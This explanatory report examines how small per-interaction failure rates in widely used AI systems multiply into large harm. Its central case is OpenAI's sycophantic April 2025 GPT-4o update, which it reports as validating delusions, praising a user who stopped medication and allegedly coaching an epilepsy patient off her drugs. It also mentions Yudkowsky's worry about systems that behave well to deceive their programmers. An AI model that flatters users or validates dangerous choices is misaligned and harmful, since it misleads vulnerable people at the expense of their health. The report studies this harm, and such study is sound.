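# How small failure rates in widely used AI systems add up to large harm

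## What does "failure rate times reach" claim?

So many people use chatbots, AI search answers and social media feeds that a fault too rare for any one user to notice can still be common across all users. If a chatbot goes wrong in one conversation out of every 10,000, and its users hold 100 million conversations with it a day, it goes wrong 10,000 times a day. A system's failure rate is the share of its interactions in which it behaves in a way its makers or users would call wrong, here one in 10,000. Its reach is the number of people who use it, or of interactions it has, in a given time, here 100 million conversations a day.

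Nobody disputes multiplying failure rate by reach, but people disagree about what the result means for the release of AI systems. Some developers argue for releasing systems early, while they are still weak, and their argument depends on a claim about how much damage a weak system can do.

### The bounded-damage argument

OpenAI made this case in early 2025 in *How we think about safety and alignment*. The company once expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that matches people at every kind of mental work, to arrive in a sudden jump. It therefore thought it sensible to treat early models with more caution than their abilities seemed to call for, and at first withheld GPT-2, its 2019 text generator. OpenAI now expects a series of steadily more useful systems. It concludes that developers make the next system safe by learning from how people use the current one, a practice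 it calls iterative deployment, and that "deployment aids rather than opposes safety".

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told the TED conference in April 2025 that the company learns to build safe systems by "getting feedback while the stakes are relatively low" (transcript in The Singju Post, 2025).

The reasoning has four steps. Capability, meaning how difficult a task a system can carry out, rises gradually. A system with low capability can do only limited damage when it fails. Releasing it exposes failures that laboratory tests miss and gives the public time to adapt. Developers can then apply what they learned to the next, more capable system.

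There is decent evidence that pre-release tests miss some failures. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* described the limited internal use of a model trained for long-running tasks. The model failed in ways that the company's pre-release tests had not caught. OpenAI paused access, built new tests and closer monitoring based on what it had seen, and then restored limited access. The company took the episode as support for iterative deployment. It supports letting some people use a system before everyone does, since the lesson came from a small group. It doesn't show whether OpenAI would have learned more from 500 million people, or how much harm that would have done to them.

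Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher who has long argued that AGI will probably kill everyone, disputes the last step. In *AGI Ruin* (2022) he grants that developers can learn a lot from weaker systems, because mishandling those systems will not kill us. But nobody would survive to learn from the failure of a system powerful enough to kill everyone, so developers have to get it right on what he calls the "first critical try". He also doubts that the earlier lessons will still apply, because some problems may appear only in very capable systems or come back after a first patch seemed to fix them. His main example is a system that behaves well to deceive its programmers, which a weak system could not do. If that problem emerges about midway through the sequence of such problems, he reasons, then around half of them will first appear after systems have begun to hide things.

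OpenAI and Yudkowsky therefore disagree about what people can learn from weak systems, and much less about how much damage those systems can do. But "bounded" can mean either that the harm stops short of extinction or that the total harm is small. Yudkowsky uses the first meaning, because survivors can learn and try again. A product that harmed 10,000 people every day for years would easily count as bounded in that sense. Altman's "relatively low" seems to make the stronger claim that the total is small, and showing that a system is weak does not establish that.

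Other critics objected to the statement's overall direction. In *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, praised the document as strong work given its assumptions but disputed several of them. Fortune (2025) reported that Miles Brundage, formerly OpenAI's head of policy research, argued that the document subtly tips the company towards releasing a model unless there is incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger. His objection matters more when the harm is spread across many users, because ten thousand small failures a day, each in a private conversation, would rarely produce such evidence until someone looked for it.

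### A weak system that everyone uses

In the same TED interview, Altman said that ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users and that something like 10% of the world used OpenAI's systems a lot. He presented this reach as part of a safety record to be proud of, but it also weakens the remark about low stakes. One conversation may carry little risk, but a change to a product with that many users can carry much more, as OpenAI learned later that month when it had to withdraw an update that made its GPT-4o model flatter users.

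A weak system that many people use can do as much harm as a much more capable system that few people use. Suppose the chatbot with 100 million conversations a day wastes an hour of someone's time each time it fails. If it fails in one of every 10,000 conversations, it wastes 10,000 hours a day. Now suppose the more capable system has the same failure rate but only 10,000 conversations a day, because its maker restricts it to a few customers. It fails once a day on average, and that failure would have to waste 10,000 hours, more than a year of someone's time, to do as much damage.

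A capable system with access to a company's computers could do far more damage in a single failure. So the comparison shows only that a system's weakness doesn't guarantee a small total, not that weak systems do more harm. Which system does more depends on whether damage per failure rises with capability faster than reach falls. Altman's worries seem to have shifted somewhat toward the harm that comes from wide reach. According to the summary of an October 2025 interview, Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence* (2025), he worries more about AI that persuades people by accident than about deliberate takeover, and accidental persuasion is dangerous mainly because so many people talk to the same few products.

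The mathematician Cathy O'Neil made an early version of the point in 2016, about software far cruder than any chatbot. Her book on scoring and ranking algorithms, *Weapons of Math Destruction*, uses its title for models that combine opacity, scale and damage. The philosopher Owen King, in a review for Loyola University Chicago, explains scale as how pervasive a model's influence is, which is the same idea as reach. A model that affects thousands of people several times a day has more scale than one that affects a few hundred people a few times a year. In an interview for 99% Invisible's *The Age of the Algorithm*, the same property appears as "widespread and important".

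O'Neil's leading case is the scoring of schoolteachers by their pupils' test results. In the publisher's excerpt from *Weapons of Math Destruction*, she writes that the formula used in Washington, D.C., appears to rely on a handful of test results from one year to the next, and she considers whether it even counts as a model before deciding that it does. In a TED talk reposted by Naked Capitalism (2017), she calls teacher scores of this kind almost a random number generator. Such a system has very little capability. Yet the legal scholar Paul Ohm, reviewing the book for Jotwell in 2017, notes that this kind of scoring affected thousands of teachers around the country, that they could see little of the formulas, and that good teachers lost jobs they loved.

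This shows that a system with almost no skill can do serious harm once institutions adopt it widely, but not that wide adoption usually leads to harm, because O'Neil's definition includes only models that did damage. King similarly objects that only "the fact that damage ensues" turns a hidden, widely used model into one of O'Neil's "weapons". Ohm likes O'Neil's book but refers readers elsewhere for a discussion that weighs the benefits alongside the harms.

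### The terms of the formula

Failures become harm only when they hurt someone, and they go on accumulating until someone stops them. The full formula therefore needs more terms than the two in its nickname:

**aggregate harm = reach per day × days × failure rate × average severity − baseline harm**

Severity is how much damage one failure does to the people it affects. Baseline harm, or the counterfactual baseline, is the harm that would have occurred over the same period without the system, for instance if people had used a search page, asked a friend or had no advice. The terms must use matching units, so if the failure rate is per conversation, reach must count conversations.

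Duration is the easiest term to forget. The chatbot in the opening example fails 10,000 times a day whether or not anyone notices. If its makers find the fault in three days, it will have failed 30,000 times; if they take 300 days, it will have failed three million times. O'Neil illustrates the difference with aircraft and algorithms. A badly designed plane crashes and everyone sees it, but a badly designed algorithm "can go on for a long time, silently wreaking havoc".

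Her point matters for iterative deployment, which works only if the people who can fix failures learn about them. O'Neil writes that baseball statisticians get results from twelve or thirteen games a day through the season, compare them with their predictions and correct their models. Teacher scoring had no such feedback. As Ohm explains, a school system that fires its bottom five percent of teachers based on the scores has already assumed the scores are right, so it has no way to find out that they are wrong. Such a failure can affect thousands of people without the people who built the scoring system learning from it.

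A few terrible cases can dominate the average severity. Imagine that 9,999 of the day's 10,000 failures waste a minute each and one kills a person who would have lived another forty years. The average loss is about 35 hours per failure, but no failure caused a loss close to that. Arithmetic can't settle how to weigh the many lost minutes against the one death, because that is a moral question.

The formula also assumes that harm is proportional to reach, which is not always true. King retells O'Neil's account of the *U.S. News* college rankings, which began in 1983 and score colleges on weighted criteria. If only a few families had consulted them, colleges would have had no reason to care. Because many families did, administrators reorganised their priorities around the criteria, and costs to students rose without a matching gain in education. The harm came from near-universal use, so a tenth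 as many readers would probably have led to much less than a tenth of the harm.

### What counts as a failure, and for whom

The failure rate looks like the most solid number in the formula, but it moves with the definition of failure. Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, uses the simplest form of the sum, in which expected failures equal the number of queries times the probability of failure per query. To estimate that probability, Broadwater put 90 prompts on risky subjects, such as fraud, weapons and privacy, to language models 100 times each. Another model then sorted the 9,000 answers from each model into types. Two of the models, Google's Gemma 3N E4B and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, came out like this:

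| Answers that count as failures | Gemma, per 100,000 queries | GPT-OSS, per 100,000 queries | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful content only | 5,361 | 1,262 | 4.3 to 1 |
| Also answers that do not openly refuse a harmful request | 19,504 | 1,715 | 11.4 to 1 |
| Also gibberish | 19,504 | 7,821 | 2.5 to 1 |

The answers are the same in every row. Gemma often hedged where it should have refused, while GPT-OSS more often produced nonsense, so the size of the gap depends on which the scorer considers worse. The rates were also measured on Broadwater's prompts. If only one in 1,000 of a product's conversations resembled them, 19,504 failures per 100,000 queries would become about 20 per 100,000 conversations. Multiplying the original rate by the product's whole traffic would overstate the failures by a factor of 1,000.

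The choice between messages, conversations and people matters just as much. A rate of 1 in 10,000 per message is about 1 in 1,000 per conversation if conversations run to ten messages, and the chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would then fail about 100,000 times a day instead of 10,000. For a single user, the chance of meeting at least one failure in *n* messages is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, where *p* is the failure rate per message. With *p* at 1 in 10,000:

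| Messages one person sends | Chance of at least one failure |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1% |
| 100 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 9.5% |
| 10,000 | 63.2% |

Someone who sends 30 messages a day reaches 1,000 in about five weeks. Over that many messages, a failure rate that sounds negligible per message gives a regular user a nearly one-in-ten chance of encountering a failure, and heavy users face most of the risk.

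This calculation assumes that failures fall at random, with each message independent of the rest. Broadwater makes the same assumption about queries and warns that it may not hold in deployed products. The assumption makes a large difference to how many people get hurt. If a million people send 1,000 messages each, a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 produces 100,000 failures. If these fall at random, they affect about 95,000 people, only about 4,700 of whom experience more than one. If they all fall on the one percent of users whose conversations happen to trigger the fault, about 10,000 people experience roughly ten each, though the failure rate and reach are the same. Random failures may be a close enough approximation for a fault like bad arithmetic. Concentrated failures are more likely for a fault that appears mostly when a user is lonely or in crisis, and ten such failures may hurt a person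 more than ten times as much as one.

### Failures, harm and harm beyond the baseline

A failure rate and a count of interactions are enough to support a claim of, say, 10,000 failures a day. They are not enough to show that 10,000 injuries occurred, or that the system caused all of them, though people who quote such figures often go on to imply both.

To support the second claim, we need to know what happened after each failure. A user who spots a wrong answer loses a few seconds, but one who acts on it may lose money or damage their health. Failures can also harm people who don't use the system, such as the teachers who bore the consequences when school districts used the teacher scores.

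The third claim needs a comparison with the world without the system, which is usually the hardest evidence to get. The dispute over social media and unhappiness is largely about this comparison. O'Neil criticises the software some judges use to estimate how likely a defendant is to offend again, because many of its questions stand in for race and class. But she also told 99% Invisible that the scores were introduced to reduce racism among judges, and the programme cites a finding by the American Civil Liberties Union that black men receive federal sentences nearly 20 percent longer than white men do for similar crimes. Biased software could still do less harm than judges would have done alone, which would make its net harm negative. New Jersey replaced cash bail with a risk algorithm carefully designed to avoid racial bias, and the number of people awaiting trial in its county jails fell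 by about 20 percent. It is unclear how much the algorithm contributed, because the state abolished cash bail at the same time.

Sarah Wysocki, one of the teachers O'Neil describes, had excellent recommendations from her principal and her pupils' parents when the Washington school district fired her, so she would very probably have kept her job without the score. The district fired 205 other teachers along with her. It might have dismissed some of them anyway, so the number of firings doesn't show how many the score caused.

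## What happened when a flattering GPT-4o reached 500 million weekly users?

In late April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users so heavily that the company withdrew it within days. Researchers call this fault sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with and flatter users at the expense of the truth or their interests. OpenAI published a detailed account of its mistakes, and journalists later interviewed many of the people involved, so the causes are fairly clear, but the amount of harm is still unclear.

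### The update and the rollback

OpenAI began rolling out the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday 25 April, according to its post-mortem of 2 May, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). It expected a subtle change, so it made no announcement.

Users on X and Reddit noticed the flattery and began baiting the chatbot into ridiculous answers, according to a February 2026 Wall Street Journal article that the Greek newspaper To Vima republished. When one user asked whether they were among the smartest, kindest and most morally correct people ever to live, ChatGPT replied that they "might actually be closer to that" than they realized.

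Other replies were dangerous. Four former US government technologists collected examples in Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025). In one, a user wrote that they had stopped taking their medication and were hearing radio signals through the walls, and ChatGPT answered that it was proud of them for speaking their truth. OpenAI acknowledged that the model had gone beyond flattery to "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions".

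OpenAI watched early usage and feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday 27 April it had decided that the model was not behaving as it should. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a chatbot receives before a user's message, as a stopgap that could reach users quickly. On Monday 28 April, when the flattering version had been fully live for about three days, the company began restoring an earlier version of GPT-4o. The rollback took about 24 hours because engineers wanted to keep the service stable.

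### How training produced the flattery

OpenAI trains each update of GPT-4o in two stages. The model first learns from examples of good answers. It then goes through reinforcement learning, in which it writes answers to a prompt, a scoring system rates them, and training makes the higher-rated kind more likely. The score combines several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. When the signals favor different answers, their relative weights determine which kind the model learns to give.

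The April update added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. This signal was useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but people also tend to approve of answers that agree with them. The same update changed how the model used its memory of earlier conversations and brought in fresher data. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change looked beneficial by itself, but that together they weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

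OpenAI hasn't published how it weighted the reward signals used to train GPT-4o, but an invented example can show how several harmless-looking changes might add up to a flattering model. Suppose the primary signal scores an honest answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.5, while user approval scores them 0.5 and 0.9. The primary signal starts with 90% of the weight and user approval with 10%, and each change moves 15 percentage points from the first to the second. The honest answer still scores higher overall after two changes, but the flattering one scores higher after the third.

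| Changes adopted | Weight on primary signal | Score of honest answer | Score of flattering answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 0.77 | 0.54 |
| One | 75% | 0.73 | 0.60 |
| Two | 60% | 0.68 | 0.66 |
| Three | 45% | 0.64 | 0.72 |

A team that tested each change separately would find that the honest answer still won every time, because flattery wins only when the changes are combined. The real update was more complicated than this, and memory's role is unclear. OpenAI saw memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence that it did so broadly.

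### Why the checks passed it

OpenAI's checks before release included offline tests, which put fixed sets of questions to a model. These covered maths, coding, chat performance and personality, and the results generally looked good. None of the tests OpenAI used to decide on a release tracked sycophancy. The Model Spec, OpenAI's public rulebook for its models, prohibited sycophancy, and staff had discussed the risk in GPT-4o for a while. The company was also researching emotional reliance, but had not yet made that work part of its release process.

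OpenAI's safety tests mostly checked whether a malicious user could get the model to help with something harmful. A sycophantic chatbot harms users who have no bad intentions, by telling them what they want to hear. OpenAI also tested answers about suicide and health. It tested for false statements and deception too, but mainly to track progress, and a bad result on those tests would not normally have stopped a launch.

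OpenAI then gave the new version to a small number of users in an A/B test and compared their reactions with everyone else's. These users seemed to like it. But the test relied on ratings, preferences and usage patterns, and the update had just trained the model to win approval. Because these measures favored flattery, a larger test would probably have made the company more confident in the same wrong conclusion.

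The only warning came from some of the expert testers who talk to each new OpenAI model before launch. They said that this model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. Nobody had asked them to look for sycophancy, and some were more worried about changes in tone and style. OpenAI trusted its good test results over their impressions, which it later called the wrong decision. The programmer Simon Willison (2025), in a blog post also titled *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, thought that the biggest miss was letting automated tests and A/B results overrule the human testers.

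The New York Times later interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for an investigation, according to the excerpts in Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality*. The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions* summarises the findings. According to that summary, OpenAI called the flattering version of GPT-4o "HH" internally, and it became the favourite in A/B tests because users returned more often. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found it too sycophantic and warned against releasing it, but management approved it to put engagement first.

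Both accounts say that testers objected and that OpenAI gave more weight to user data. OpenAI described the testers' concern as a vague unease and said it had evidence that users liked the model, while the Times described a team that had correctly identified the fault but was overruled in favor of a growth target. The Times account relies partly on former employees, some of whom may have grievances, but OpenAI's post-mortem does list "usage patterns" among the things its A/B tests measured.

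### The missing failure rate

OpenAI never published the share of replies in those days that were sycophantic, or the share that endorsed something dangerous. The number of people who used the updated model is also uncertain, because 500 million is the weekly figure for all of ChatGPT, and not all of those people will have used the update before OpenAI withdrew it.

Suppose that 300 million people used the updated GPT-4o. If one in 10,000 of them received a reply that led to real damage, the update hurt 30,000 people, and at one in 100 it hurt three million. Both rates are guesses, and OpenAI has released nothing that would let outsiders tell which is closer. Screenshots of the replies can't be used to estimate the rate, because people post the most absurd ones and often provoked them on purpose.

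OpenAI could probably have estimated how often the model failed. After it launched GPT-5 in August 2025, its safety team analysed a sample of conversations to estimate how many users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. Scoring a sample of replies from 25 to 27 April for dangerous agreement, and doing the same for the week before, would have given a failure rate and a baseline. Researchers at Georgetown asked for similar comparisons in July 2025. They noted that OpenAI had published only high-level summaries of its fixes and had not arranged independent verification. They also asked whether the company had told affected users that the advice they received came from a faulty model.

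### GPT-4o after the rollback

The rollback reached everyone within about a day, but it restored a March version of GPT-4o that was also sycophantic. By March 2025, according to The Decoder, Altman was already receiving emails from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as nobody had before, and some of their conversations with it involved delusions. People who worked on the model told the Wall Street Journal that OpenAI had trained updates to GPT-4o on millions of comparisons in which users picked the answer they preferred. The thumbs signal in the April update made an existing tendency stronger and more obvious.

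A chatbot that calls an ordinary user one of the finest people ever to live is easy to catch, which helped limit the April update to four days. The milder version stayed in place for roughly 100 days, from the end of April until GPT-5 arrived in August. If traffic stayed the same, a version that failed only one-twentieth as often as the April update would have produced more failures in those 100 days than the update did in four.

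OpenAI tried to retire GPT-4o when it launched GPT-5. Many users complained that the new model was colder, some said they had lost a friend, and the company quickly restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers. In October 2025, OpenAI was still under the pressure that had helped the April update pass its review. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" over competition and told employees that the safer version was not connecting with users. A linked memo set a goal of raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year.

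OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026. It said publicly that daily use had fallen to 0.1% of users, which could still mean hundreds of thousands of people. People briefed on the decision told the Wall Street Journal that the company had also found it hard to contain the model's potential for harm.

Some of those users believe that GPT-4o saved their lives. Brandon Estrella, a marketer in Arizona, says it talked him out of a suicide attempt in April 2025 and helped him repair his relationship with his parents. More than 20,000 people signed petitions over its retirement. Accounts like his are no better as proof of cause than accounts from people who say it harmed them, but if the model did prevent some deaths, counting only those it contributed to overstates its net harm. Nobody has a good count of the deaths it prevented or contributed to.

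### Crises, deaths and lawsuits

The New York Times identified nearly 50 cases in which people had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. The Human Line Project, a support group for people harmed by chatbots, had compiled 300 cases of chatbot-related delusions by February 2026 and said that most involved GPT-4o. According to Digital Trends, the Wall Street Journal in October 2026 linked at least seven suicides, one murder-suicide and one mass shooting in 2025 to extended ChatGPT conversations, though other AI models were implicated in some of the cases.

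These counts overlap, so they can't be added together. They probably miss many similar cases, because they include only people whose families, lawyers or friends came forward. The cases also can't establish that long conversations caused the crises, only that the two occurred together. People who are already becoming ill may turn to a chatbot more, and among hundreds of millions of users some would have died by suicide whichever product they used. GPT-4o's large share of the cases doesn't prove that it was worse than other models, since it was the one most ChatGPT users used until August 2025.

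The best-known death is that of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California who began using ChatGPT for homework in September 2024 and later confided in it. In March 2025 he told it that it was his only friend. According to PolitiFact's *Chatbots' 'friend'-like qualities draw scrutiny*, ChatGPT replied that his brother had met only the version of him that he let his brother see, but that it had seen everything and was "still your friend". This was about a month before the April update, so the update can't explain the exchange. His parents sued OpenAI and Altman in August 2025 after he died by suicide. OpenAI called the death a tragedy but denied responsibility, arguing that he had shown risk factors long before he used ChatGPT and had broken its terms of use.

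Seven more parties sued in November 2025. Early in 2026, a California judge consolidated 13 suits involving users who had killed themselves, attempted suicide, suffered breakdowns or, in at least one case, killed someone else. Lawsuits then became more frequent. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes separate but coordinated suits against OpenAI that eight state attorneys general announced on 14 October 2026, and counts five private complaints from the same period. Two days later, Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents plaintiffs, announced three new suits, one of them over the death of a 15-year-old.

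A suit filed on 27 October 2026 gives unusually detailed evidence of how GPT-4o behaved with one person over a long time. Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old Amazon engineer, had had epilepsy since she was 14. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication* summarises her parents' complaint, which alleges that GPT-4o designed a schedule that cut her seizure medicine from 400 milligrams a day to nothing in about 25 days. No doctor had approved it. She died on 12 February 2026, the day before OpenAI withdrew the model, and the medical examiner recorded sudden unexpected death in epilepsy.

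The New York Times reviewed more than 270,000 messages between Wan and ChatGPT, according to Mint's *OpenAI faces lawsuit over GPT-4o's alleged role in woman's death* (2026). She raised concerns about stopping the medicine at least 158 times, and the chatbot reportedly told her not to worry. Her parents say that by 2025 she was sending more than 1,500 messages a week. If the logs bear this out, the model repeated the same dangerous mistake to one person for weeks, rather than making a rare random error that happened to reach a heavy user. OpenAI called her death heartbreaking and said that newer models are better at recognising when someone needs urgent help. It had not yet answered in court when IBTimes UK reported on the suit.

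The Hindustan Times' November 2026 round-up, *From murders to suicides*, covers the Raine case and suits over a murder-suicide in Connecticut and a shooting at Florida State University. It reports no verdict in any of them. The newest suit it describes comes from a man who alleges that ChatGPT helped his wife plan to poison him. Prosecutors had already dropped the criminal case against her for lack of evidence. Trials may settle whether ChatGPT caused particular deaths, but they won't show how many it caused in total, because courts hear only the cases people bring.

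### Whether later models flatter less

In its post-mortem, OpenAI promised to treat behaviour problems, such as unreliability or a bad personality, as reasons to block a launch even when A/B test results look good. It also promised to test for sycophancy before release, give more weight to human testers, let some volunteers try models early, and announce even subtle updates. It said it had learned that no launch is "small" and that far more people were asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice than a year earlier.

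OpenAI's own numbers have improved a lot since then. The company said that GPT-5 cut sycophancy by more than two-thirds compared with its predecessor. Its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reported that an update on 3 October 2025, made with help from more than 170 mental health experts, reduced undesired responses in sensitive conversations by 65–80%. By October 2026, OpenAI reported that newer models followed its policies in roughly 99% of responses during long simulated conversations about self-harm, up from 86% for an earlier model.

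If failures were independent, a person who received 20 such replies would still have an 18% chance of getting at least one that broke the policy, compared with 95% at the older rate.

Outside researchers have also found improvement, though less of it. For *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026), a team based mainly at Princeton had another AI model play a user with delusional or conspiratorial ideas in 20-turn conversations. Research assistants copied its messages into the ordinary ChatGPT website and graded every reply. GPT-4o showed three times as much bad behaviour per turn as GPT-5, with stronger instances counting for more. But GPT-5 was only slightly better at good behaviour such as pushing back, and it was still sycophantic. The two human graders agreed only moderately, but the main results were the same with either one's grades.

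The same researchers found that how a model is tested matters nearly as much as which model it is. Most outsiders test through the API, the connection that software developers use, because those tests are easy to automate. GPT-4o behaved almost twice as badly there as on the website, while GPT-5 behaved somewhat better there. One API model completely reversed its behaviour between two tests two months apart. An outside test may therefore measure a version that users never see, or one that has since changed.

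In *DelusionEval*, Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) used 589 stretches of real chat, mostly with GPT-4o, from 18 people who reported psychological harm. At each user message, they gave other models the chat up to that point, and a judging model scored the new reply.

| Behaviour in the reply | Original chats | GPT-4o, replayed | GPT-5.4, replayed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophantic | 62.2% | 35.5% | about 21% |
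| Delusional | 86.2% | 50.3% | 15.6% |
| Treats the user as a friend or partner | 67.0% | 36.0% | 11.1% |
| Helps with harm | 11.7% | 6.7% | under 1% |

The fair comparison is between the last two columns. The researchers chose these stretches of conversation because the original chatbot had behaved badly in them, so almost any new reply would look better, including one from GPT-4o itself. For the same reason, the percentages don't measure how often the models fail in ordinary use. The researchers note on the project's Stanford page that replaying chats may miss features of the real product, such as memory across conversations, and so may understate the problem in some settings. Their judging model agreed with human raters only about 78% of the time.

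GPT-4 Turbo, the model before GPT-4o, did better in these tests, giving delusional replies 32.3% of the time and sycophantic ones about 21% of the time. GPT-5.4 had therefore only returned to GPT-4 Turbo's level of sycophancy, after the more capable GPT-4o had made it worse. Long conversations remained a weakness. Adding 350 earlier messages to the chat raised the rate of failing to discourage self-harm in a user with suicidal thoughts from 30.0% to 41.1%. Some other companies' models improved much less on the original chats, and one version of xAI's Grok 4.20 still gave delusional replies about 70% of the time.

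*"AI Psychosis" in Context* (Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues, 2026) compared five models at different points in a simulated 116-turn delusional conversation. GPT-4o was among the riskiest and GPT-5.2 among the safest, 404 Media reported. Transluce, a nonprofit AI lab, found that the later GPT-5.6 Sol was less likely to reinforce delusional beliefs or encourage unhealthy dependence. An earlier GPT-5 did worse in role-play tests described in eWeek's *Experts Sound Alarm as ChatGPT-5 Reinforces Delusions, Study Finds*. When a character spoke of purifying himself and his wife with fire, the model did not challenge him at first, and it suggested emergency services only after the scenario escalated.

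OpenAI was still adjusting ChatGPT's tone on 29 October 2026, when it updated GPT-6 Luna, the model that free users get, to make answers shorter and less flattering. According to Infobae's *ChatGPT gratis responde más corto y adula menos, pero cometió más errores* (2026), the new version made more factual errors than the one released three weeks earlier on all six of OpenAI's measures, though fewer than the August model. Its score on the company's mental health test fell from 51.73 to 48.68, a drop of about three times the standard error that OpenAI gives for the new version. OpenAI's note on the update included no comparative results for flattery, so outsiders cannot tell how much the update reduced it.

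## How many people do rare chatbot failures touch?

OpenAI never published how often the flattering version of GPT-4o failed. Since then, OpenAI and Anthropic have each searched real conversations for signs of trouble, and their results are the best public evidence of how many people rare chatbot problems reach. OpenAI counted users in distress, and Anthropic counted conversations in which its chatbot, Claude, might mislead someone, but neither company counted injuries.

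### Distress among ChatGPT users

In October 2025, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* estimated what share of users show signs of three problems in a given week. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, and Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis* converted the shares into numbers of people.

| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | People per week | Share of messages |
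|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.03% |

The suicide percentage for users covers only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the percentage for messages also covers implicit signs of suicidal thoughts. Some users show signs of more than one problem, so adding the rows would count them more than once.

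The per-message rates are much lower than the per-user rates, but they describe the same people. If 0.07% of users send the 0.01% of messages that suggest psychosis or mania, each of them sends, on average, one worrying message for every seven messages of any kind that an average user sends. If the average user sends 20 messages a week, each affected person sends about three worrying messages a week.

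All of these figures measure prevalence, the share of users or messages that show a condition, whether or not ChatGPT caused it. A man whom ChatGPT persuades to see a doctor about his delusions counts the same as one whose delusions it endorses. To estimate failures, we also need to know how often ChatGPT replied badly to these people, and OpenAI published only how much that share had fallen. In conversations about severe mental health symptoms, the October update to GPT-5 cut the share of bad replies by 65% compared with the August version. If the August version replied badly to 10% of the 560,000 people with signs of psychosis or mania, the update cut the number from 56,000 a week to about 20,000. If it replied badly to 1%, the number fell from 5,600 to about 2,000.

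OpenAI did publish absolute scores from a test of more than 1,000 difficult mental health conversations, in which the new model behaved as intended 92% of the time and the previous one 27%. The remaining 8% shouldn't be used to estimate how many of the 560,000 people encounter a failure each week, because OpenAI picked test conversations that were likely to make a model fail, and it warns that the error rates don't represent ordinary traffic. Experts also don't fully agree on what counts as a failure. Clinicians who graded the same replies agreed with each other only 71–77% of the time.

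OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) reported more than 900 million weekly users in February 2026 but gave no new rates. At the October rates, about 630,000 people a week would show signs of psychosis or mania, and 1.35 million would show signs of suicidal planning.

### How many of them would be in distress anyway?

Many people are in crisis in any given week, whether or not they use a chatbot. According to the National Alliance on Mental Illness, an American charity cited by Platformer, 12.6% of Americans aged 18 to 25 had serious thoughts of suicide in 2024. That is a yearly figure, so it isn't directly comparable with OpenAI's weekly one. But even if each of those young people had such thoughts in only one week of the year, about 0.24% of the age group would have had them in an average week, more than OpenAI's 0.15%.

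The comparison is rough because most ChatGPT users aren't young Americans, many people who think about suicide never tell a chatbot, and OpenAI counted only users who showed explicit signs of planning or intent. Still, nothing in OpenAI's figures suggests that suicidal people are unusually common among ChatGPT users. The figures also don't rule out that ChatGPT causes harm, because several thousand more people pushed into crisis each week would barely change a total of 1.2 million.

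A month before OpenAI published its rates, Sam Altman made his own estimate in an interview with the broadcaster Tucker Carlson, reported by Fortune (2025). He said that about 15,000 people worldwide die by suicide each week, and that if 10% of them use ChatGPT, about 1,500 people a week may have talked to it and still killed themselves. "We probably didn't save their lives," he said. Fortune checked his starting figure against World Health Organization data, which show about 720,000 suicides a year, or nearly 14,000 a week. If 10% of those people use ChatGPT, that is about 1,400 users a week.

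Altman multiplied the share of the world's population that uses ChatGPT by the number of suicides worldwide. His estimate contains no failure rate, and it doesn't establish that the 1,500 people ever mentioned suicide to ChatGPT. It also assumes that ChatGPT users die by suicide at the same rate as everyone else, which in effect assumes that ChatGPT makes no difference. His figure is therefore close to the number of users who would have killed themselves without ChatGPT.

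If ChatGPT raised or lowered its users' risk of suicide by 1%, the baseline of 1,500 deaths a week would change by about 15, or nearly 800 a year. Nobody would notice this in the weekly totals, since chance alone would typically move them by about 40.

### Conversations in which Claude might mislead

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) came closer to counting failures, because they rated what the chatbot said as well as the state of the user. The four researchers, two of them from Anthropic, looked for conversations that could lead people to form false beliefs, make moral judgments that weren't really their own, or act against their values. They called the first risk reality distortion potential.

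The researchers took a random sample of about 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. To protect privacy, they had AI models read the conversations. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first discarded those with negligible risk, such as purely technical ones, which left 110,233, or about 7%. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated each remaining conversation for each risk as none, mild, moderate or severe. For moderate and severe ratings, Opus also looked for evidence that the user had adopted a false belief or done something they regretted, which the researchers called actualized disempowerment. Finally, Opus grouped similar conversations and summarised them.

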